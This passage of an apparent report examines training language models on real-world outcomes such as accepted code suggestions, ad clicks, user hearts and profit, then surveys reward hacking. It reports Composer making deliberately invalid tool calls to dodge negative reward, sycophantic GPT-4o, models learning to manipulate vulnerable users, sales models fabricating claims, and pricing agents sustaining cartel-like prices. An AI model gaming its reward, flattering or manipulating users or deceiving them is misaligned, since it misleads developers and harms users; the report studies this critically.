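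Market conditions change, too. A model trained on a rising market learns to buy when prices fall, and may keep buying through a long decline. Other traders can find the same pattern and trade on it until the profit is gone. This doesn't happen in most kinds of sim-to-real transfer, such as training a robot to walk, because the environment doesn't change in response to what the model has learned.

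Measuring the drop from backtest to live trading would require running the same unchanged model in both. Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 report only backtests, and *LiveTradeBench* reports only live results, so none of them provides this comparison. It would also take years, because trading returns are noisy. With backtest and live periods of equal length, detecting a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 2 to 1 with an expected $t$ of 2 would take about eight years of each.

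It is hard to find a trading record that is both long enough for training and free of leaks. Replayed prices go back decades, but only the months since the LLM's training data ended are safe to use, and they are too few to separate skill from luck. Live trading avoids leaks but produces evidence only in real time. A developer might collect enough in four years to recognise a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, but would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

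## Clicks, kept edits and replies from users as reward

A trading agent's results come in slowly and mostly depend on the same few markets. A company with millions of users can turn their reactions into rewards, and it can collect evidence much faster because most users react independently of one another. But a click or an accepted suggestion may have little to do with what the user needed.

### Accepted suggestions

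Cursor, the AI code editor, first trained on user reactions with a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day in total. If Tab shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

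$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It doesn't have to output an estimate of that chance, and Cursor can move the threshold by changing the two numbers. The full reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and whether Tab can jump elsewhere in the code.

A simpler approach is to train a second model to filter out bad suggestions. According to Jain, an outside programmer found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used such a filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself, since Tab already represented the code in a much richer way than a small filter would.

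The software also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop in which the editor reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The model therefore gets a bad reward if the programmer steps away from the keyboard before responding to a suggestion.

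Cursor reports that the trained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49, down from 70. Tab seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers concentrate, but it isn't evidence that Tab got better at writing code.

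A programmer can also accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so acceptance doesn't show whether the code was kept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says a heavy focus on acceptance could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for the number of characters programmers accept and keep, and says a new model raised that number by 20%.

### A new Composer every five hours

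In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real users avoids having to simulate them. Each cycle works as follows:

1. Cursor serves the latest version of Composer to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.
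2. The editor records how these people respond, and Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of interactions into rewards.
3. The training software updates all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and starts again.

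The cycle takes about five hours. Users usually react within an hour of seeing an edit, so most rewards arrive in time. Getting rewards in time will become harder as agents work alone for longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but more informative, because the user will be judging finished work.

Cursor doesn't publish the reward formula, which it had to change after Composer learned two ways to exploit it. But Cursor says it trains the model on its own recent interactions with real users, which this report calls training on live outcomes. FutureWorld's forecasting agents also trained on live outcomes, but their forecasts didn't affect anyone, whereas Composer's mistakes end up in users' code.

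### Fresh data and large batches

Cursor keeps the cycle short so that its data is almost on-policy, as the policy gradient formula requires.

Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training makes the model more likely to overdo a behaviour after it has stopped helping. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Composer asks a clarifying question in 10% of requests, when the best rate is 20%. Questions earn above-average rewards in the data, so an update raises the rate to 20%. New data would now show no benefit from asking more, but a second update on the old data might push the rate to 30%.

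In principle, a developer can correct old data by giving each rollout a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

A rollout's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound. If the new model makes every token of a 500-token reply 1% more probable, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, and if it makes every token 1% less probable, the weight is about 0.007. A few rollouts then dominate the average, and the estimate becomes very noisy. Collecting new data avoids this, and Cursor shortened the cycle for Tab to between one and a half and two hours.

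The batches have to be large because rewards from real users are noisy. A user normally sees one reply to each request, so GRPO has no other replies to the same request to compare it with. The reward then depends on the difficulty of the request and the patience of the user as well as the quality of the reply, and the developer has to average over many requests to remove those differences.

Suppose users keep 80% of an agent's edits, and a change in its behaviour would raise this to 81.8%. An experimenter who knew which change to test would need more than 7,000 edits in each group to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. Training has to find many such changes at once, with none of them identified in advance.

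### Cursor's A/B results

Cursor also ran A/B tests, in which it randomly gave users different versions, and reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor measured these results itself and gives no confidence intervals or sample sizes. With billions of tokens of interactions in each cycle, it probably had enough users to rule out chance. It would be more useful than the intervals to know the starting rates, whether the first two measures were part of the training reward, and exactly which versions Cursor compared. For example, if the changes are relative and 10% of users used to send a dissatisfied follow-up, about 9.7% do now.

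The drop in latency makes the other two results harder to interpret, because users may complain less about an agent that answers sooner. The test also doesn't show whether five hours of user data improve Composer more than the same computing time spent on simulated tasks. Cursor still uses simulation, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for a later model, Composer 2.5, as for Composer 2.

### Ad text trained on clicks

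Meta has published a much more detailed account of training a model on user behaviour. In its tool for advertisers, a language model suggests several rewrites of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions of the ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a version of the model trained to write ads that more people click on.

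Jiang and colleagues took the training data from an older feature that let advertisers test several human-written texts for one ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so the ads in each test differed only in their text. For each pair of texts, they labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs, and each text had at least 2,000 views.

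The pairing matters because click-through rates depend on much more than the wording. If restaurant ads get more clicks than ads for flats, for example, a model trained on unpaired ads could mistakenly learn that the word "menu" makes people click. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) argue more generally, in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, that a developer who trains on readers' responses has to separate the effect of the text from everything else that affects the response.

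Even in these pairs, some of the difference in clicks may come from the audience. Meta's software optimises which version to show, and it may show the two versions to different kinds of people.

Jiang and colleagues fitted their reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, as developers do for ordinary preference models, except that the "preferred" text was the one with more clicks per view. The model correctly identified that text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

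This figure is low partly because many labels are wrong. Suppose the true click-through rates of two texts are 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. The worse text will have the higher measured rate about 36% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with only about 64% of such labels. Texts with more views have more reliable labels, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the model's errors.

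They then used PPO to train the language model to maximise

$$r(x, y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

Here $x$ is the advertiser's text, $y$ is the new version and $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from where it started, and the last term counts tokens, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the two penalties. After a certain number of steps, the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by using a second reward model, fitted to different data, and asking people which texts they preferred.

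AdLlama was trained on records of real clicks on past ads written by people. Jiang and colleagues call this a single round of offline training, and suggest using the results of AdLlama's own ads in later rounds.

### The ten-week trial

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama ($p = 0.0296$), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the trial is good evidence of some improvement, but the size is very uncertain. Simply dividing total clicks by total views gave a larger difference, 3.04% for the earlier model and 3.44% for AdLlama, but that method gives more weight to advertisers with many views.

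Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, presumably because they liked its suggestions better. The extra versions could have raised the click-through rate even if the typical text was no better, because Meta's software favours the versions that do best and had more to choose from.

The trial doesn't show that real outcomes make a better reward than human preferences, because Meta used neither as a reward when it taught the earlier model to write ads. Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a general chatbot that Meta had already trained on human preferences. Meta then trained the earlier model only to imitate ads rewritten by a larger language model or by contractors. A model trained with the same PPO method on human raters' choices between ad texts might have done just as well as the one trained on real outcomes,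 but Meta would have needed a third group of advertisers to test this.

### Clicks, purchases and coming back

Advertisers usually want sales rather than clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the purchase rate is a far noisier measure because purchases are so rare. Suppose 3.1% of views lead to a click and, hypothetically, one click in fifty leads to a purchase. Detecting a 6.7% relative increase between two versions of an ad's text would take roughly 110,000 views of each version for the click rate, but more than 5 million for the purchase rate, and very few ads get that many.

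A drawback of using clicks as reward is that ad text can attract curious people who never buy anything. Jiang and colleagues describe the extra clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they infer this improvement, since they report only clicks, views and the number of ads.

Clicks are also noisy, and fitting a model to them helps by pooling evidence from many similar cases. At Baidu, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompting to Alignment*, trained a language model to suggest further searches. They judged individual clicks too random and too rare to label each list of suggestions directly, so they fitted a small model to 14 days of logs to predict the chance of a click on each suggestion. They then trained the language model to write lists of suggestions with high predicted chances of a click. They report click-through rates up to 60% higher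 than those of other language models.

A developer can check such a reward model on real people before training on it. *PushGen* (2025) describes a test that sent two notifications for the same videos to audiences of about the same size. Picking the better notification every time would have gained 14,463 clicks, and the researchers could measure how close their reward model came to that gain.

Simulated readers don't yet seem to be a good substitute for real ones, though they would be cheaper. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) had language models stand in for readers in past headline tests from the website Upworthy. The models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people. Adjusting the answers to match real readers closed the gap, but this requires results from real readers.

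Outcomes that take days or weeks to appear are even harder to use as reward. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot. One goal was for users to return. They fitted a model to predict 39 things a user might do after each reply, such as reporting an insight, complaining, or coming back within a certain number of days. They then scored possible replies by a weighted sum of these predictions.

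Choosing replies only by the predicted chance that the user would return worked poorly. One reply in a long conversation hardly affects whether someone comes back next week, so the predictions for different replies were nearly the same. Combining 26 signals distinguished between replies much better and raised predicted retention more than twice as much.

Those figures come from conversations with simulated users. Zhu and colleagues had checked their retention predictor against 16 live experiments. When the simulation and the live experiment both showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time. The team then trained a model on the combined score and report that it significantly improved long-term retention in a live test. Better retention doesn't establish that users' mental health improved. The company couldn't measure symptoms on this scale because surveys burden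 users and many stop answering them, but it cites evidence that people who use Ash more also tend to improve more.

### Replies as scores and corrections

A click gives only a yes or a no, but users who write back often explain what was wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns both whether an action worked and what was wrong with it. The system is designed for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer. It treats whatever happens after each of the agent's actions as feedback, such as the user's next message, an error from a tool or the result of a test.

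A separate language model scores the action +1, −1 or 0 based on this feedback. For example, a user who asks the same question again is probably dissatisfied, while a passing test suggests success. The personal-agent setup has only one reply to each message, so the system uses the score directly as the advantage.

If the feedback contains a useful correction, the judging model also turns it into a short hint. Suppose the user writes, "you should have checked the file first." The system adds the hint to the original prompt and asks the agent's model how probable each token would now be. For a token $a$ after history $h$, the difference is

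$$\Delta = \log \pi(a \mid h, \text{hint}) - \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

Training makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely. If the hint raises the probability of a token that starts a file check from 10% to 60%, the difference is $\log 6$, or 1.79. The system caps it at 1 in the personal-agent tests because extreme values can make training unstable. For the same reason, it generates three hints and uses the one that makes the model's likely tokens overlap most with those it predicts without a hint.

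A score applies to the whole reply, while a correction can show which words to change. Corrections are less common because many users say thanks or move on, so the system adds the two training signals together. Cursor used similar textual feedback to train Composer 2.5 on behaviours ranging from coding style to how the model communicates.

To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users who worked on school maths problems. A student wanted answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, with no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions it took, on average across the users and five runs, before the agent met a user's wishes in its first reply three times in a row.

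| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes for the agent | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a similar tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores with corrections was clearly better than using either alone. But Mem0 and Cognee, which don't change the model's weights, did about as well as the full method when each user had a separate model. They were faster for the student. Retraining had an advantage only when the users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the three users' wishes are related.

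The experiment is also easier than real use. Zhou and colleagues found that their paid participants wrote shorter and vaguer messages than simulated customers do, so real users would probably offer fewer clear corrections. The preferences were simple enough to check with a word count or a list of phrases. The often-quoted rise in a personalisation score from 0.17 to 0.76 also involved a simulated student, and it comes from an earlier version of the paper, which The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* summarises.

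Wang and colleagues also trained agents for more general tasks, using the judging model's scores for individual steps as well as the final result. Adding the step scores raised a tool-using agent's score on competition maths problems from 0.19, when trained on the final result alone, to 0.25. The same change raised the score of an agent that operates a graphical interface from 0.31 to 0.33, measured on tasks it had trained on. OpenClaw-RL is a way to train on live outcomes, but its measured gains all come from simulations and benchmarks that didn't involve real users.

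### What a label records

AdLlama's reward model has the same form as a preference model and is fitted in the same way, but to clicks instead of raters' opinions. In a sense it combines preference models and real outcomes, which section headings in this field often contrast. So a developer needs to ask what event each label records, and whether the reward is that event or a model's prediction of it.

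| Reward | Event behind the label | Model between event and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference model | A paid rater chooses one of two replies | Yes, fitted to the choices |
| AdLlama | One text gets more clicks per view than another | Yes, fitted to the clicks |
| Ash | The user says or does one of 39 things | Yes, fitted to later behaviour |
| OpenClaw-RL | The user replies or a tool returns a result | Yes, a language model interprets it |
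| Cursor Tab, simplified | The programmer presses Tab or doesn't | No |

Labels based on real events are not always closer to what the developer wants than a paid rater's judgments. A user knows whether an answer solved their problem, but a rater can judge things the user would miss, such as whether a medical answer is correct. Clicks and return visits don't depend on anyone's stated opinion, but a person can click on a misleading headline or return to an app out of habit.

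The last column matters because a fitted model predicts how people would react, and it can be wrong about replies unlike those in its data. If AdLlama starts writing a new kind of ad that the reward model overrates, those ads will keep getting high scores until Meta refits the reward model to new clicks. Tab's reward falls within hours if it starts showing a new kind of bad suggestion, because programmers reject it. A fitted model can, however, score millions of drafts without any user seeing them.

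### Hearts against raters' preferences

Another Meta trial comes closest to a direct comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can add to replies from the company's chatbot as a training signal. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in the million examples used to fit their reward model, to give it enough to learn from.

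They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward had. The baseline learned from two reward models trained on paid raters' judgements of helpfulness and safety, and the other two also used the hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
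| Baseline | 0 | 0.1% | |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

In a million prompts, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280, an increase too large to be luck. The moderate version's increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. Even that interval assumes that every prompt is independent, although some users must have sent many.

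Adding hearts to the reward therefore got more hearts from users, but somewhat lowered the helpfulness score predicted from raters' preferences. Each source of reward did better on its own measure, so we can't tell from the trial which one makes a better chatbot. The trial also only added outcomes to preferences and never tested outcomes alone. Han, Chen and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and the biggest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

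One reason for choosing hearts was that people who give more of them are more likely to stay. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The aggressive version raised the share of hearts by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds of staying active by about 0.02%. The correlation could easily exist because people who already like the chatbot give it more hearts.

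The reward model nevertheless predicted very well which chatbots would get more hearts. Across ten chatbot versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts. However, none of those versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so the correlation could be weaker for a chatbot that has learned to score well on the reward model.

A fairer trial would train two chatbots from the same starting model with the same number of labels, one on outcomes and the other on raters' choices. It would then compare them on a measure that neither reward included, such as whether people finished what they came to do. Cost is probably not the main obstacle for a company of Meta's size, since each of these training runs took 256 GPUs for one or two days.

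## How each kind of reward is gamed

When Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, it became bubblier and collected more hearts, but it did not clearly become more useful. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the measured reward without producing what the developer wanted that reward to measure. Advocates of training on real-world outcomes hope to avoid much of this, because a bad answer that pleases a rater still has bad consequences.

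### The case for grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its effects. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate, so the rater's knowledge limits how good the agent can become. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure an action's effects. People can still supply these, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty instead of judging the recipe on paper.

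"Welcome to the Era of Experience" distinguishes rewards based on an action's consequences, which it calls grounded, from rewards based on someone's opinion of the action. It counts measurements from a materials simulator as grounded, along with profit, sales and likes, so this distinction is different from the one between reality and simulation.

Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine several such numbers into a reward that suits the user's goal, instead of giving an agent one number and leaving it to run. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. It would adjust the combination over time based on the user's reported satisfaction, so people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as managers change a target when they see staff gaming it. Silver and Sutton concede that this offers "no guarantee of perfect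 alignment".

A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, strongly disputes that anyone already knows how to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare. A more immediate difficulty is that the proposed correction relies on user satisfaction, which an agent can also learn to game, and on somebody noticing the problem before it has done much harm.

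Drawing on their experience training Composer on Cursor's users, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users, they say, need working code and object when it is bad, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. But they consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training, because every stage of collecting data and turning it into a reward may contain a mistake that the model can exploit. Their argument that a higher reward means a better model depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the cases below differ mainly in how well it does.

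### Over-optimising a preference model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of how preference models are gamed. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of them. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score.

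They measured how far training had moved the language model by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL distance from its starting point. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain is back to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.5, for example, the gain would peak at 1.36 when $d$ reached 2.7, and would be gone by the time $d$ reached 7.4.

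The decline also appeared without any training, when the team generated $n$ responses and kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. The team chose the formula $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for this method after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but it wouldn't make the gold score fall. In the earlier example of 100 refund agents, half of the winner's lead was luck, but choosing the winner still helped. The fall more likely happens because the reward model overrates certain kinds of response and training moves towards them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A refund agent trained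 on it would learn to apologise constantly, even though apologies alone eventually reduced spending in the Uber experiment.

Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, as Meta did with AdLlama. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Training the reward models on more data did help, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance.

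Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data allows a developer to go. For $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$, the largest possible gain is roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so they can't be used to identify a response better than the best of those.

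Moving the model further than $\log(pM)$ therefore adds risk without any gain the data can support. Extra data helps only slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by about 22%. The square-root-logarithmic form fitted the team's experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%. But a model again supplied the "true" preferences, so neither study located the peak for human judges.

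The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on comparisons. Refitting the reward model to fresh feedback slows the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

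Quality doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Quality may also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO on a substitute for correct answers. On 84 test questions, its accuracy fell from 50% after 15 of 476 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. By the end of training, on a separate set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so someone who judged them by their legal style would have thought the model was improving.

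### Approval from users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, reports that OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which weakened the influence of its other reward models. Testers had instructions to check tone and style but none to check for sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly off, but users rated it well in A/B tests, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

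The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the A/B test results all came from real users of the product. The tests missed the sycophancy because they relied on much the same thing as the reward, which was how people felt about a reply soon after reading it. A model that has learned to win that approval will do well on both. Users eventually exposed the sycophancy, as Jackson and colleagues would expect, but through complaints that weren't part of the reward.

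Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, which would be much harder to notice than obvious flattery.

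Such a small group is enough because the model's choices depend on the user's messages. If the model can recognise vulnerable users, it can change its behaviour towards them without losing approval from the other 98%, so the reward doesn't penalise the change. The change would barely show in average approval. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

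The result requires only that some users, even atypical ones, reward bad treatment and that the agent can recognize them from their messages. Real people may still be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or may give fewer ratings afterwards.

### Two exploits in Composer

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to exploit the reward during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so it never received a negative reward for failing.

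Training probably encouraged the broken calls indirectly, even though the software threw those examples away. On hard tasks, most genuine attempts fail, so training makes them less probable. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so whatever training doesn't discourage becomes more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

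Discarding data was more dangerous here than in FutureWorld, because Composer's own actions determined which examples Cursor discarded.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. The share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise this share.

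Cursor had also deliberately let its Tab model hold back, but only when the programmer was unlikely to accept a suggestion. The same option caused harm in Composer because nobody had decided when the model should stop being rewarded for holding back.

These cases only partly support the claim that real users expose cheating. In the second case, Cursor noticed the problem from the rate of edits, which it was tracking separately. The questions may well have annoyed users, but their reactions alone didn't correct the reward. A sandbox that counts every unfinished task as a failure would also have penalised both exploits. Live training did provide evidence that something had gone wrong, but some customers got a worse product in the meantime.

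### Sales, votes and attention

A company that trains a model to sell things may teach it to exaggerate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by having Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. One training method had the model imitate the winning version. Another, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

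El and Zou then had the trained models compete against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and harm | Model | Wins against untrained version | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
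| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm increased in nine out of ten comparisons across all measures and both training methods, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, the product description of a watch case didn't mention its material, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

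The headline percentages make the changes look larger than they do in the table. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's substantial increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. But the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is only about three more pitches in 1,024, which is within the variation between repeated runs of the same check. That rise came from training with text feedback, but the abstract pairs it with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method. Text feedback raised the share of contests won by 5.9 percentage points, and no actual purchases were involved.

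The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The audiences were simulated, but one check used real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that the persuasive effect also holds for real people. It is weaker evidence about deception because, like the simulated audiences, these people chose from the text alone and never received a product.

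After a real sale, a customer who discovers that the case isn't silicone can return it or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications in this way. A shop that trains its model on sales minus returns would therefore reward lying less than one that trains on orders. This approach works less well for votes and social media posts, since a reader may never learn that the number of deaths was wrong, and voters can't take back their votes.

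### Profits from high prices

A firm's profit subtracts returns and refunds, so profit is harder to inflate with false claims, but it can still rise at the expense of people outside the firm. For example, two competing pricing agents might both learn to keep prices high, and each firm's books would show this as good performance.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether training on profit leads to such collusion. They trained small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices in a simulated two-firm market. GRPO credited each price with that period's profit plus discounted later profits, so an agent could in principle learn that a price cut now would provoke a response later.

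High prices alone don't prove a cartel. A cartel lasts only if a firm that undercuts the others can expect punishment. To test for this, Tran and Yu paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. They then duplicated the running market, including all the random numbers it would use, and forced one firm in the duplicate to cut its price by 10% for one period. Any difference in the rival's later behavior between the two markets had to come from the cut.

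| Rival during training | What the agent learned | Profit when paired with its copy | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | Close to the competitive level | None |
| A rival that repeats the agent's last price | To keep its own price high | 1.50 times the competitive level | None |
| A rival that often undercuts | To match its rival's last price | 1.49 times the competitive level | Matches the cut |

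The figures for the last row come from the main run. The agents made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs with the undercutting rival, and in two of those only narrowly. Small cuts stayed profitable even in those four runs.

The agents that trained against themselves didn't learn to collude, which counts against the idea that rewarding profit inevitably produces cartels. But the experiments used small models, scripted rivals and a very simple market, so they don't show that deployed agents are safe. Two pairs of agents earned nearly identical profits and charged customers the same high prices, but only one pair would punish a firm that lowered its prices. A developer or regulator who looks only at profits can't tell these cases apart.

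This is reward hacking if the owner wanted profit to come from better service, or wanted the agent to obey competition law, because the reward left those aims out. If the owner wanted profit by any means, the agent did its job.

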